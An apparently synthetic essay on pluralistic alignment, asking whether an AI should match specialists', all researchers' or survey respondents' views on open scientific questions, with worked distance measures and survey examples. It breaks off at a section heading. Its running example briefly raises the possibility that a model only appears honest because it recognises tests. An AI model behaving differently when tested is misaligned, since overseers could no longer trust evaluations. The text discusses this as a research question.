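# Which researchers' views an AI should match on open scientific questions

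## What it means to match a population's views on a research question

Pluralistic alignment is the area of AI research that studies how a system should answer when people disagree. Most of this work is about values and politics, where no single answer is correct. Scientists also disagree, and many of them may ask the same AI system their questions.

Suppose a developer trains a language model not to deceive its users, then trains it further to make it better at mathematics and programming. Suppose also that researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, disagree about whether the model will stay honest. Some expect the later training to weaken its honesty, some expect the honesty to last, and others think it is too early to say. Most of them use the same AI assistant, and each eventually asks it this question. If the assistant always gives the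 same answer, the field's disagreement could shrink without any new evidence, because that answer reaches most of the field, while a colleague who always gives the same answer is only one voice among many.

The assistant could avoid this by giving each answer as often as the researchers would. That requires defining what counts as matching, finding a way to measure it, and deciding which researchers to match.

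### The definition and its limits

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, defined the property that the assistant would need. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population when, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give any particular response as that population is. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, write the condition as a formula:

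$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, M is the model and G is the reference population, the group whose answers the model should match. If 70% of G say that the honesty will wear away, the model should say so in 70% of conversations. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, replace the equals sign with ≈ because the right-hand side is an estimate from human data.

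Sorensen and colleagues describe such a model as well calibrated with respect to the population. Usually, though, a forecaster is called well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A model that matches a population perfectly can still be wrong in most conversations if most of the population is wrong.

Sorensen and colleagues also define a different aim, Overton pluralism. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, regardless of how much support each has. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the honesty training, such an assistant would set out all three positions in one response.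 This can create false balance by making a marginal view seem equal to a dominant one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could reduce this risk by reporting how much support each answer has.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" puts advice-giving under Overton pluralism, along with tasks where several approaches are welcome, such as writing mathematical proofs. The uses it lists for distributional pluralism are simulating a population, piloting a survey and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. The assistant in the running example answers researchers' questions, so it looks more like an adviser than a simulation. Making it match the share of researchers who hold each view would therefore extend distributional pluralism beyond the uses the paper lists.

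Sorensen and colleagues also state two limits of the method. First, because it is proportional, the model repeats common opinions more often, even harmful ones. Restricting it to a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, might reduce this problem. Second, somebody must choose the population beforehand, and it is unclear which population that would be for a general-purpose product like ChatGPT. Two years later, Shetty and colleagues still listed this choice as a central challenge. Sorensen and colleagues also note briefly that for many open-ended questions, it is unclear whether any data on response frequencies exist. Such data may well be missing for most narrow questions in a young science.

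### Which researchers

A developer could choose from at least four populations for the honesty question. The first is specialists, the researchers who work on the question itself or in its immediate field, which here means the people who study how well safety training holds up. The second is all active researchers in the wider discipline, including the specialists, and that discipline could be alignment or the whole of machine learning. The developer could also settle for the people who answered a survey on the subject, or use the people who wrote the published literature, whose papers can be counted without a survey.

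Survey methodologists distinguish between the target population, the sampling frame and the respondents. The target population is the group the survey is supposed to describe. If a developer wants a model to match that group, it is also the model's reference population. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers draw the people they invite, such as everyone who published at two large machine-learning conferences. This frame omits some members of the target population, such as an alignment researcher at a company who never publishes. The respondents are the invited people who answer, so a conference author who deletes the invitation is not among them. If the people who answer hold different views from those who do not, the survey has nonresponse bias.

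So a developer who tunes a model to a survey's percentages has matched the respondents' views. The model matches the target population's views only if neither step changed the share of people holding each view.

### Measuring the distance

Suppose someone has nevertheless obtained the shares for two of these populations and asked a model the honesty question many times. All the numbers here are invented.

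| Answer | Specialists | All active researchers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honesty wears away | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| The honesty lasts | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Too early to say | 10% | 20% | 15% |

A simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The distance between two distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. It equals the fraction of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The differences between the model and the specialists are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30, and the distance is half of that, 0.15. The differences between the model and all active researchers are also 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the distance is the same.

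The model sits halfway between two populations that are 0.30 apart, so a reported distance of 0.15 isn't useful unless the developer names the population. Retraining the model to answer 70/20/10 would reduce its distance from the specialists to zero and double its distance from all active researchers. Whether that counts as progress depends on which population the model was supposed to match. The same problem arises with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which many papers use and which compares each distribution with the average of the two. On that scale, with natural logarithms, the model is still nearly as close to one population as to the other, at about 0.012 from the specialists and 0.011 from all active researchers.

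Even when the population is named, a single distance score can hide important errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe a system that predicts 70/30/0 where people chose 70/20/10. Its distance is only 0.10, so by this measure it would match the specialists better than the model in the table does. But it would never answer that it is too early to say, which one specialist in ten believes. Wu and Bodhwani also describe two groups of equal size, one of which prefers an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the combined population perfectly, at 50/50, but its distance from each group is 0.6. In a science with rival schools, a model could report the field's overall split correctly and attribute each view to the wrong school.

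Sampling error adds to this. If the specialists' 70% came from 50 replies drawn at random from a large group, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction. Specialist communities can be small, so differences as large as those in the table may be partly due to sampling error in the human figures.

### One answer or the whole spread

The formula doesn't specify what a single user sees. One option is a sampled answer, which the model draws at random according to the shares. If a hundred researchers ask about the honesty training and the model follows the specialists, about seventy hear that it wears away, about twenty hear that it lasts, and about ten hear that nobody can tell yet. Together the answers reproduce the field's disagreement, but no researcher learns about the disagreement from the one answer they receive.

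If the model states the distribution, all hundred researchers read that specialists split roughly 70/20/10. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the difference with the shape of the Earth, using figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults. A model that samples from those figures will assert in about one conversation in ten that the Earth is flat. A model that describes the spread can instead report that most people think it is round, a minority thinks it is flat, and the scientific evidence favours the majority. Wagner and Abend prefer the description, mainly because a sampled answer hides the range of views it is supposed to represent.

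A model that always states the distribution of views fails the literal definition of distributional pluralism, because it gives the same response every time and the population does not. Wagner and Abend place it closer to Overton pluralism, and its response does resemble an Overton answer with the level of support added for each view. Stating a distribution and sampling from it also need separate tests. Wu and Bodhwani point out that sampled answers and self-reported percentages are different observations of a model. Models seem to be better at describing human distributions than at sampling from them.

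An AI that states the distribution of views still has to choose a population, because 70/20/10 and 40/40/20 each accurately describe some group's views. But it can name the population it chose, or give both sets of figures. A researcher who receives a single sampled answer cannot tell which population's distribution it was drawn from.

Neither form gives the probability that the honesty will wear away. A share is the fraction of a population that holds a view, while a credence is the probability that one person or model gives to a claim. If every specialist thought it 60% likely that the honesty would wear away, and a survey made each pick the likelier outcome, the share would be 100% but each specialist's credence would still be 60%.

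### Settled questions and two kinds of open ones

How much sense it makes to match a population's views depends on the question. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, and count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. By that definition, it is settled that further training can change a model's behaviour. A model that reserved some share of its answers for dissenters on this question would be giving some users a false answer.

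An open research question is one on which competent researchers disagree or withhold judgement because the evidence does not yet settle it. Some open questions will be settled later. One example is whether a particular model that passes a set of honesty tests will still pass them after a particular course of further training. Somebody can run the training and repeat the tests. Until then, the share of a population that holds each view can stand in for an answer, and afterwards anyone can check which population was closer to the truth.

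Some open questions have no agreed test. Suppose a model becomes more capable and still passes the same honesty tests. One researcher concludes that the model is still honest. Another replies that it has only become better at recognising tests, and the two cannot agree on an observation that would settle the question. In such cases, a developer can check whether an AI's views match those of the chosen population, but has no outcome to show whether the population is right.

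The honesty question can be of either kind, depending on its wording. It is decidable when it is about a named model and a fixed set of tests, but becomes harder to settle by any agreed test when it is about safety training in general or systems that do not exist yet. A survey that words the question loosely may record a disagreement that is partly about what the question means.

### What recent work on pluralism covers

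Researchers built most of these methods to study values and public opinion. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects, with coverage up to October 2026. Only 29 of them specify both what the model should do with disagreement and which real people serve as the reference. Those people are general populations, the inhabitants of countries and regions, or demographic subgroups. None of the 29 works uses a scientific field, although the scheme would allow it, since any defined population can qualify. Wu and Bodhwani say their collection is not a census of the literature, so work on scientists' disagreements may exist outside it.

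Individual papers give the same impression. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how well eight models cover the range of views that 1,208 participants, representative of the United States, hold on 60 questions. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1 is full coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe the task as concerning subjective queries with no single correct answer, which excludes any research question that evidence could later decide. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses data about human values. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports tests on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from cross-national opinion surveys, and on VITAL, a healthcare set. Healthcare is the closest these papers come to a scientific subject, and even there Shetty and colleagues' example is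 medical advice that might change with the patient's culture.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' open-ended answers with the claims that people made in free-form responses. It reports that models cover fewer of those claims once the user reveals what she believes. If the same happens with technical questions, a researcher who tells an AI research assistant that she expects the honesty to last would hear less from it about the reasons to doubt that.

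The same formula and distance measure work for scientific questions, but the population is harder to choose. In opinion research, the task usually determines the population. Someone who wants to model Japanese public opinion, for example, needs answers from people in Japan. For a question about honesty training, the task doesn't settle whose answers to match, and there is a case for both the specialists and the wider discipline.

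## Specialists in the field or all active researchers

In the invented table for the honesty question, 70% of specialists but only 40% of all active researchers thought the honesty would wear away. A real gap of that size could have two explanations. The specialists may have learned something by working on the question, in which case a developer should match them. Or people who already expected safety training to fail may have been more likely to specialize in it. If so, the 70% mostly reflects who chose to enter the field, and the views of all active researchers are the better guide.

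### What people learn by doing the work

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He reported in 1974 that none of them succeeded using published papers alone, and that every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. Part of what the builders knew had never been published, and some of them could not have written it down.

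Collins and Robert Evans later called this kind of skill contributory expertise, which they define in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) as enough expertise to contribute to the science of a field. They contrast it with interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the work competently with those who do it, but not enough to do it. They also use an older term of Collins's, the core set, for the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy. This set is often small, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups, and includes both supporters and opponents of a claim.

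Collins's best-known case shows why the core set might deserve special weight. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that his aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built their own bars and mostly found nothing. An outsider could count one positive result and several negative ones, but a negative result means little if the detector was bad. The obvious way to test a detector is to see whether it picks up the waves, but physicists disagreed about whether there were any. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. The physicists he interviewed resolved it partly by using what they knew about one another's work, such as who was careful and whose apparatus had failed before.

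If that is how scientists decide which results to trust, most of the discipline can't do it. Collins and Evans conclude that in a specialised technical dispute, scientists from other specialities have no more standing than other citizens. For example, someone who has run honesty training and read thousands of the resulting transcripts may know that a popular test is easy for a model to recognise, while a machine-learning researcher who works on image compression probably doesn't.

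But some of the physicists Collins interviewed judged results by the experimenter's nationality or the prestige of the experimenter's university, so not everything that circulates inside a core set is knowledge. A core set is also an unstable target for a model, because with only a dozen members, one person changing her mind shifts the share who hold a view by about eight percentage points.

### Agreement on climate change by level of expertise

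The best-documented example of views differing with expertise is human-caused global warming. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists, most of them at American institutions, to take a short survey, and 3,146 answered. Overall, 82% said that human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures. Seventy-nine respondents named climate science as their area of expertise and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of the 77 in this group who answered the question, 75 (97%) said yes. The figure was 64% (23 of 36) among meteorologists and 47% (48 of 103) among economic geologists, who study deposits such as ores and fuels.

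*Consensus on Consensus* (2016), by John Cook and colleagues, reviewed six independent studies and found that between 90% and 100% of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were causing recent warming, and that agreement rose with expertise. In *Consensus Revisited* (2021), Krista Myers and colleagues repeated the Doran and Zimmerman survey ten years on, with 2,780 Earth scientists. Agreement was 91% overall, 98.7% among the 153 people whose climate expertise they had confirmed independently, and 100% among the confirmed experts who had published at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019.

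The 79 specialists made up 2.5% of the people who answered Doran and Zimmerman's survey. A model that matched all the respondents would give the specialists' views almost no weight, even though the definition of "all active researchers" includes them. It would answer no, or say it was unsure, in nearly one conversation in five, on a question where the specialists were almost unanimous.

Human-caused warming is a useful check because it is no longer an open research question in the sense used here. The specialists were closer to the known answer, and the other Earth scientists moved towards them over the next decade. But the specialists already agreed on this question, so this case doesn't show that specialists who are still split 70/20/10 have the right split.

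### How self-selection can produce the same gap

People choose their fields, and some fields attract mainly people who accept a premise. Presumably most people who run telepathy experiments for a living think telepathy may exist. A developer who always deferred to specialists would have to make the AI share that view too. This selection can continue after people enter a field, because researchers who stop believing the premise have a reason to change subjects, and those who stay have careers that depend on it.

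A little arithmetic shows how strong the selection has to be. Let p be the share of the whole discipline that holds a view, and suppose that people who hold it are k times as likely as the others to become specialists. If nobody ever changes her mind, the share s among specialists satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the honesty question, p is 0.4 and s is 0.7, so k is 3.5. If researchers who expect the honesty to wear away were three and a half times as likely as others to go into the subject, the whole 30-point gap would appear even if nobody learned anything. That is plausible, since worrying that safety training will fail is a common-sense reason to study it.

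People may enter a field because they have correctly seen that there is a real phenomenon to study, so self-selection doesn't make the specialists wrong. But it means that the larger share of believers among specialists adds little evidence to what the same people believed before they started. The strongest argument for matching all active researchers is that they include people who looked at the subject and decided to work on something else. Some of them did so because they found the premise unconvincing, and a survey of specialists leaves them out.

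### Theism among philosophers of religion

The most extreme gap is in philosophy. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, 100 questions about their philosophical positions. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 19% of the 1,770 philosophers who answered the question about God accepted or leaned towards theism, and 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary for readers of the forum LessWrong, breaks the answers down by speciality, concentrating on a narrower group of departments chosen to be comparable with those in a 2009 survey. The table shows three of the questions, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

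| Question and answer | Speciality | Specialists | All philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| God: theism | Philosophy of religion | 74% (27) | 13% (645) |
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | Decision theory | 73% (22) | 43% (470) |
| Mind: physicalism | Philosophy of mind | 60% (135) | 59% (630) |
| Mind: physicalism | Philosophy of cognitive science | 78% (73) | 59% (630) |

Theists are a small minority of philosophers overall (13%) but a large majority of philosophers of religion (74%). The 74% is imprecise because there are so few philosophers of religion, but sampling error cannot account for a gap of 61 points. For selection into the field to explain the whole gap, theists would have to be about 19 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in the philosophy of religion.

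There is some evidence on whether learning helped produce the theist majority among philosophers of religion. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion open questions about their beliefs, how those beliefs had changed, and what had drawn them to the subject. Seventeen (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates first encountering philosophical objections to theism. Thirteen (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to religious belief. These changes left the group with four fewer believers than it would otherwise have had. If these answers are typical, studying the arguments did not create the theist majority, so most of its members must have been theists already.

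More of De Cruz's respondents lost their belief than gained one, but most respondents were theists, so more people could lose their faith than acquire one. An individual unbeliever may still have been more likely to become a believer than a believer was to lose faith. Philosophers who lost their faith and then left the field would also be missing from the survey, which would make the remaining group look more stable than it was.

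De Cruz recruited through a philosophy mailing list and two blogs, and relied on respondents' own accounts of what had influenced them. She warns that respondents may not recognise every influence, and that philosophers like to think of themselves as guided by argument, so they probably understate the influence of upbringing and personal experience. She concludes that such factors definitely shape the views of philosophers of religion. She concludes only tentatively that this should worry them, because she thinks people can sometimes respond rationally to the same evidence in more than one way.

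The second row of the table, on Newcomb's problem, is harder to explain by selection. In this puzzle, a transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds a million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take the opaque box or both. Most people first hear of the puzzle in a philosophy class, so few students can have chosen decision theory because they already wanted both boxes. The decision theorists probably learned to take both. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* nevertheless calls them "astonishingly wrong" and raises the question of which other fields did better. The same commentary uses theism and a question about time to judge how healthy each speciality is. Judging specialists this way requires already knowing the answers. Someone who thinks taking both boxes is right would read the same row as proof that decision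 theory works.

Physicalism is the view that the mind is entirely physical. In the physicalism rows, philosophers of mind hardly differ from philosophers in general, so it makes little difference which of those two groups a developer chooses. Philosophers of cognitive science, who also have a claim to be the specialists, are 18 points more physicalist than philosophers of mind, so the choice between the two specialities matters far more than the choice between specialists and all philosophers.

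### A direct test on extraterrestrial life

Astrobiology seems likely to attract people who already believe in life beyond Earth, since it studies such life and nobody has found any. Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025), in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, tested whether astrobiologists are more optimistic than other scientists because sceptics stay away. In February 2024 they emailed 1,176 astrobiologists, of whom 521 answered within two weeks, and 1,397 scientists from outside the field, of whom 534 answered. Both groups rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement that at least basic life likely exists elsewhere in the universe.

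Agreement was 86.6% among the astrobiologists and 88.4% among the other scientists. The difference of 1.8 points is well within sampling error, which is about four points either way when comparing groups of this size. The survey therefore provides no evidence that selection raised agreement, and if both sets of answers are representative, an effect of more than two or three points is unlikely.

The two groups did differ in both strong and overall disagreement, and both differences were statistically significant. Only 0.4% of astrobiologists (about two people) strongly disagreed, compared with 2.4% of the other scientists (about 13). Vickers and colleagues tentatively conclude that astrobiologists are less likely to reject the statement, although no more likely to accept it. This is the pattern one would expect if committed sceptics avoid the field, but the effect is small and rests on very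 few people.

One reason for caution is that Vickers and colleagues defined "astrobiologist" broadly. They included, for example, chemists who study the origin of life on Earth and publish in the journal *Discover Life*, but who do not usually ask questions that assume life elsewhere is likely. Vickers and colleagues say that their sample contained very few scientists whose careers assume extraterrestrial life exists, and that this may be why they found no selection effect on agreement.

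Such an effect could disappear in the overall figure. Suppose that a tenth of the sample were committed searchers for alien life, that 98% of them agreed, and that the rest agreed as often as outsiders do. Overall agreement would then be 89.4%, one point above the outsiders' figure. A survey of this size could not detect that difference, even though the searchers' rate of agreement would be almost ten points higher than everyone else's.

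The statement was also easy to agree with, since it says only that life is likely to exist somewhere in a very large universe. When astrobiologists rated similar statements, agreement fell to 67.4% for complex life and 58.2% for intelligent life, with 10.2% disagreeing about intelligent life. The two groups could differ more on those statements, but Vickers and colleagues put them only to astrobiologists.

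They also found no significant difference in optimism between physicists and biologists, despite the common belief that physicists are more optimistic because they think about the size of the universe, while biologists think about how complicated life is. When asked, a group may turn out not to hold a view even if there is a convincing explanation for why it would.

### When two disciplines both have a claim

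When a question belongs to more than one field, "the specialists" may include groups that disagree sharply. For *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 people, mostly economists and other social scientists with a few natural scientists, how much damage various amounts of warming would do to the world economy. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of the mainstream economists.

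With so few natural scientists, the exact ratio means little. The direction has persisted, however, and Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, argue that the economists were simply wrong. Much of their case concerns DICE, a model that Nordhaus built to weigh the costs and benefits of limiting emissions. In its 2018 version the fraction of world output lost to warming is

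$$D(\Delta T) = 0.00227 \times (\Delta T)^2$$

where ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius. The loss is about 2% of output at 3°C and about 8% at 6°C. The curve is smooth, so it leaves out tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Keen and colleagues set these modest losses beside physiological research which found that at 5.5°C of warming New York would have 55 days a year of deadly heat and humidity.

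Their most telling example is Nordhaus's misreading of a paper from another field. In support of leaving tipping points out, he cited a 2008 study by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues, which he took to show that no critical tipping point had a time horizon of less than 300 years until the world had warmed by at least 3°C. But the 300 years in the study were the time an ice sheet needs to finish melting once it has tipped. The tipping itself could come within this century, and the study put Greenland's threshold at 1–2°C. Collins and Evans would expect this kind of mistake from a scientist who works outside the core set. Lenton is a co-author of the critique, so he is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check this point against the 2008 paper.

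On the general question, economists can answer that climate scientists know what warming does to ice and rainfall but have no special knowledge of how farmers and firms adapt. The people who know most about economies are calm, while those who know most about the climate are alarmed. Pooling the two groups doesn't help much, because the share holding each view then depends on how many people from each group are invited to the survey.

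A better method is to split the question. A developer could match climate scientists on when ice sheets tip and economists on how economic output responds to a given physical change. The developer could split the honesty question similarly. Researchers who study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, know most about how far further training changes a model, while those who study deception know most about whether a test would reveal the change. Neither group is the obvious authority on the combined question.

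### The certainty trough

People differ in how sure they are as well as in which answer they give, and closeness to the work can have the opposite effect on certainty. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who built and tested the instruments knew how much judgement went into the accuracy figures, and had doubts about them. People who were committed to the missile programmes but did not produce the figures mostly took them at face value. Outsiders who were hostile to the programmes, such as supporters of the manned bomber, doubted them most of all. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

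For an AI that matches a population, this mostly affects the share who say it is too early to tell. In the invented table, 10% of specialists and 20% of all active researchers gave that answer. If MacKenzie's pattern held for honesty training, those numbers could well be reversed, because the wider discipline includes many engineers who build products on top of safety-trained models and have every reason to assume the training works. Matching all active researchers would then give users a more confident assistant than matching the specialists who run the tests.

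The people who build a model don't always doubt it more than its users do. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent several years among climate modellers, and in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) she reported that some were so attached to their models that they found it hard to keep a critical distance. Meteorologists who worked with observations could be better at seeing where the models went wrong. In her account, the builders were sometimes among the people most certain of the models. This may be because modellers also use the models they build, and many alignment researchers are in the same position with their own training methods.

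The certainty trough is consistent with the climate surveys, because specialists can agree almost unanimously on the cause of warming and still be unsure about the size of the effect. A survey can detect a certainty trough only if each respondent gives a probability or a range.

### Where the line runs in practice

A developer who wants an AI to match specialists' views still has to decide who counts as a specialist. Doran and Zimmerman counted respondents who named climate science as their expertise and also published mainly on climate change. Myers and colleagues set a higher threshold for their top group, at 20 papers in five years. In the PhilPapers Survey, respondents chose their own areas of specialisation from a list. De Cruz stated that her survey was only for professional philosophers of religion and left readers of her announcement to decide whether they qualified.

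Each method has its own bias. Publication counts favour people who write many papers, and they depend on editors and referees, who may be readier to publish views they share. These counts also miss company researchers who never publish, even those with more contributory expertise than most authors. A field defined by its journals can include researchers from neighbouring fields, as in the astrobiology survey. Anyone can call themselves a specialist, so self-description lets in enthusiasts. It may also exclude sceptics who work on the question but dislike the field's name. For example, someone who studies whether models deceive their users, and concludes that they mostly don't, may not call herself an alignment researcher.

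Collins's core set suggests a different rule, which is to include everyone whose work bears on the question, whatever they call themselves and whichever side they are on. For the honesty question, this would mean anyone who has trained models for honesty, tested how long that honesty lasts, or published a serious criticism of such tests. The rule reduces one kind of self-selection because it brings in critics from outside the field. Applying it takes more effort than counting papers, and somebody has to judge which criticisms are serious.

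The developer can vary her rule for whom to count and see how the share of researchers holding each view changes. If the shares stay about the same from the loosest definition to the strictest, as they do for philosophers of mind and physicalism, the choice hardly matters. If they rise steadily with involvement in the field, as agreement on warming does, either learning or selection could be responsible, and she can't determine which by distinguishing levels of expertise more finely.

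### Telling knowledge from selection

A record of accurate predictions is evidence that specialists don't agree merely because the field recruited people who shared a view, since such recruitment gives them no reason to be right about results that nobody has seen yet. Climate science has such a record. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and the number rose to 14 after adjusting for differences between the emissions and other influences that the modellers had assumed and those that occurred.

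Specialists don't always predict results better than other researchers. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a simple online task under various incentives. The academics were fairly accurate on average, but those who were more senior, had more citations or worked more closely on the subject did no better than the others. Restricting the population to specialists would have made a developer's AI no more accurate on these questions.

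The same could be done for honesty training. Before a set of training runs, specialists and other researchers would each give a probability that the honesty will wear away, as measured by a fixed set of tests. Somebody would then score the forecasts, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose the specialists say 70% each time, the others say 40%, and the honesty wears away in 12 runs out of 20. The specialists' average score is then 0.25 and the others' is 0.28. Chance alone would typically move that difference of 0.03 by about 0.07 in 20 runs, so the result wouldn't show which group forecasts better. A useful comparison needs many more runs, or questions on which the two groups' forecasts differ more.

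A second kind of evidence would come from recording researchers' views when they start graduate school and again some years after they choose a speciality. The first record would show how far the speciality attracts people who already hold its prevailing views, and any later change could reflect what they learned. A change alone would not prove learning, however, because newcomers may also drift towards their colleagues' opinions. De Cruz's respondents recalled their earlier views from memory. Records made at the time would be more reliable and would also include the people who left. A young field could start collecting them now, since many of its future specialists are still students.

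Neither kind of evidence fully applies to questions that have no agreed test. A developer might give specialists extra weight on the long-run version of the honesty question because they predicted the short-run results well. This assumes that skill at predicting short-run results carries over to long-run ones. That is a reasonable guess, and better than relying on job titles, but it is weakest for systems very different from any the specialists have worked with. Where specialists and the wider group of active researchers differ widely and nobody has a track record, the assistant would do better to give both sets of figures and mention that people who expect the training to fail may be more likely to study it.

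## The people who answered a survey

An assistant can report what specialists and the wider discipline think only if somebody has asked them. A survey is the only direct measure of their beliefs, and its organisers can ask exactly what a developer wants to know, such as whether a model will stay honest after further training. But the people who answer may be a few hundred out of several thousand.

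### Researchers' impressions of their own field

Without a survey, a developer would have to rely on impressions of what a field thinks. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested how accurate such impressions are in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In May and June 2022 they asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The survey targeted everyone who had published at least two papers in the previous three years in venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. They counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327 (5%) completed the survey. Respondents' predictions of how many colleagues would agree were badly wrong for four of the statements.

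| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |

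A developer who had asked NLP researchers to describe their field would have estimated support for the scaling view at nearly three times the measured level. Respondents' confidence did not indicate how accurate they were. Those who called themselves completely confident in their predictions of the field's views were off by 21 points on average, more than any other group, although most of the differences between groups were within sampling error.

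Respondents predicted some of the results accurately. They expected 49% to agree that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did. People who are unsure tend to guess near the middle, and Michael and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for some of the errors.

It is also possible that the predictions were right about the field and the 327 respondents were unusual. If 47% of the 6,323 researchers held the scaling view, those who rejected it would have to have been more than four times as likely to answer the survey (8.1% against 1.9%) for only 17% of respondents to hold it. That is hard to believe, so most of the misjudgement is probably real, but a smaller difference in response rates could explain several percentage points of the gap.

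### The ten-second survey

Few scientists answer surveys. Recent ones on research integrity and on the origin of COVID-19 had response rates of 7% and 15%, and the 2021 repeat of the climate survey reached 25%. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tried to get a higher response rate by asking for only ten seconds of each person's time. A local coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed the scientists there, because the team expected people to be more likely to answer someone from their own institution. The email linked to a single statement, which scientists rated on a five-point Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey recorded only each scientist's answer, institution and broad field.

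In June 2023 the team invited 20,085 scientists to rate the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. Of these, 6,807 (33.9%) answered, and 93.2% of them agreed. The team wanted to learn what a strong consensus looks like in such a survey. If 7% did not agree with something so well established, 93% agreement on another question may be about the most this method can show. The team has since recruited 50 more institutions, bringing the network, which is run from Durham University, to about 50,000 scientists.

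In 2025 the Durham group asked hundreds of astrobiologists whether scientists had probably found extraterrestrial life, polling them within days of two announcements. In April researchers reported possible traces, on the exoplanet K2-18b, of molecules associated with life on Earth, and a press release called them the "strongest hints yet" of extraterrestrial life. In September NASA announced that a Martian rock named Cheyava Falls had mineral spots of a kind that microbes often form on Earth. Vickers, who works in the Durham group, reports the responses. The row for ordinary disagreement was calculated by subtraction, and its K2-18b figure is approximate.

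| Answer | K2-18b | Mars rock |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagree | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |

Someone who had followed the headlines would probably have guessed much more support than 6.6%. Agreement was only 8.5 percentage points higher for the Mars rock, but strong disagreement was 24 points lower. The five-point scale showed this difference, which a count of supporters would mostly have hidden.

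### What a neutral answer means

"Neutral" was the most common answer about the Mars rock. Vickers suggests that people who choose it may find the evidence inconclusive, have an intermediate level of confidence, or think the claim too speculative to accept or reject. Vickers and colleagues add that some people use the middle option to avoid answering.

An AI that matches the poll should behave differently under each of these readings. If the neutral astrobiologists found the evidence inconclusive, the AI should express that view in 40% of conversations. If they hadn't read the research, they have no view to match, and dropping them raises agreement from 15% to 25% for the Mars rock and from 7% to 9% for K2-18b. If they had intermediate confidence, the poll has recorded a credence as a refusal to take sides.

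The organisers could separate these cases by offering "the evidence does not settle it" and "I don't know the evidence well enough" as different answers, or by asking for a probability. Either change would make the survey take longer to answer, and the Durham method depends on quick responses.

### People nobody invited and people who did not reply

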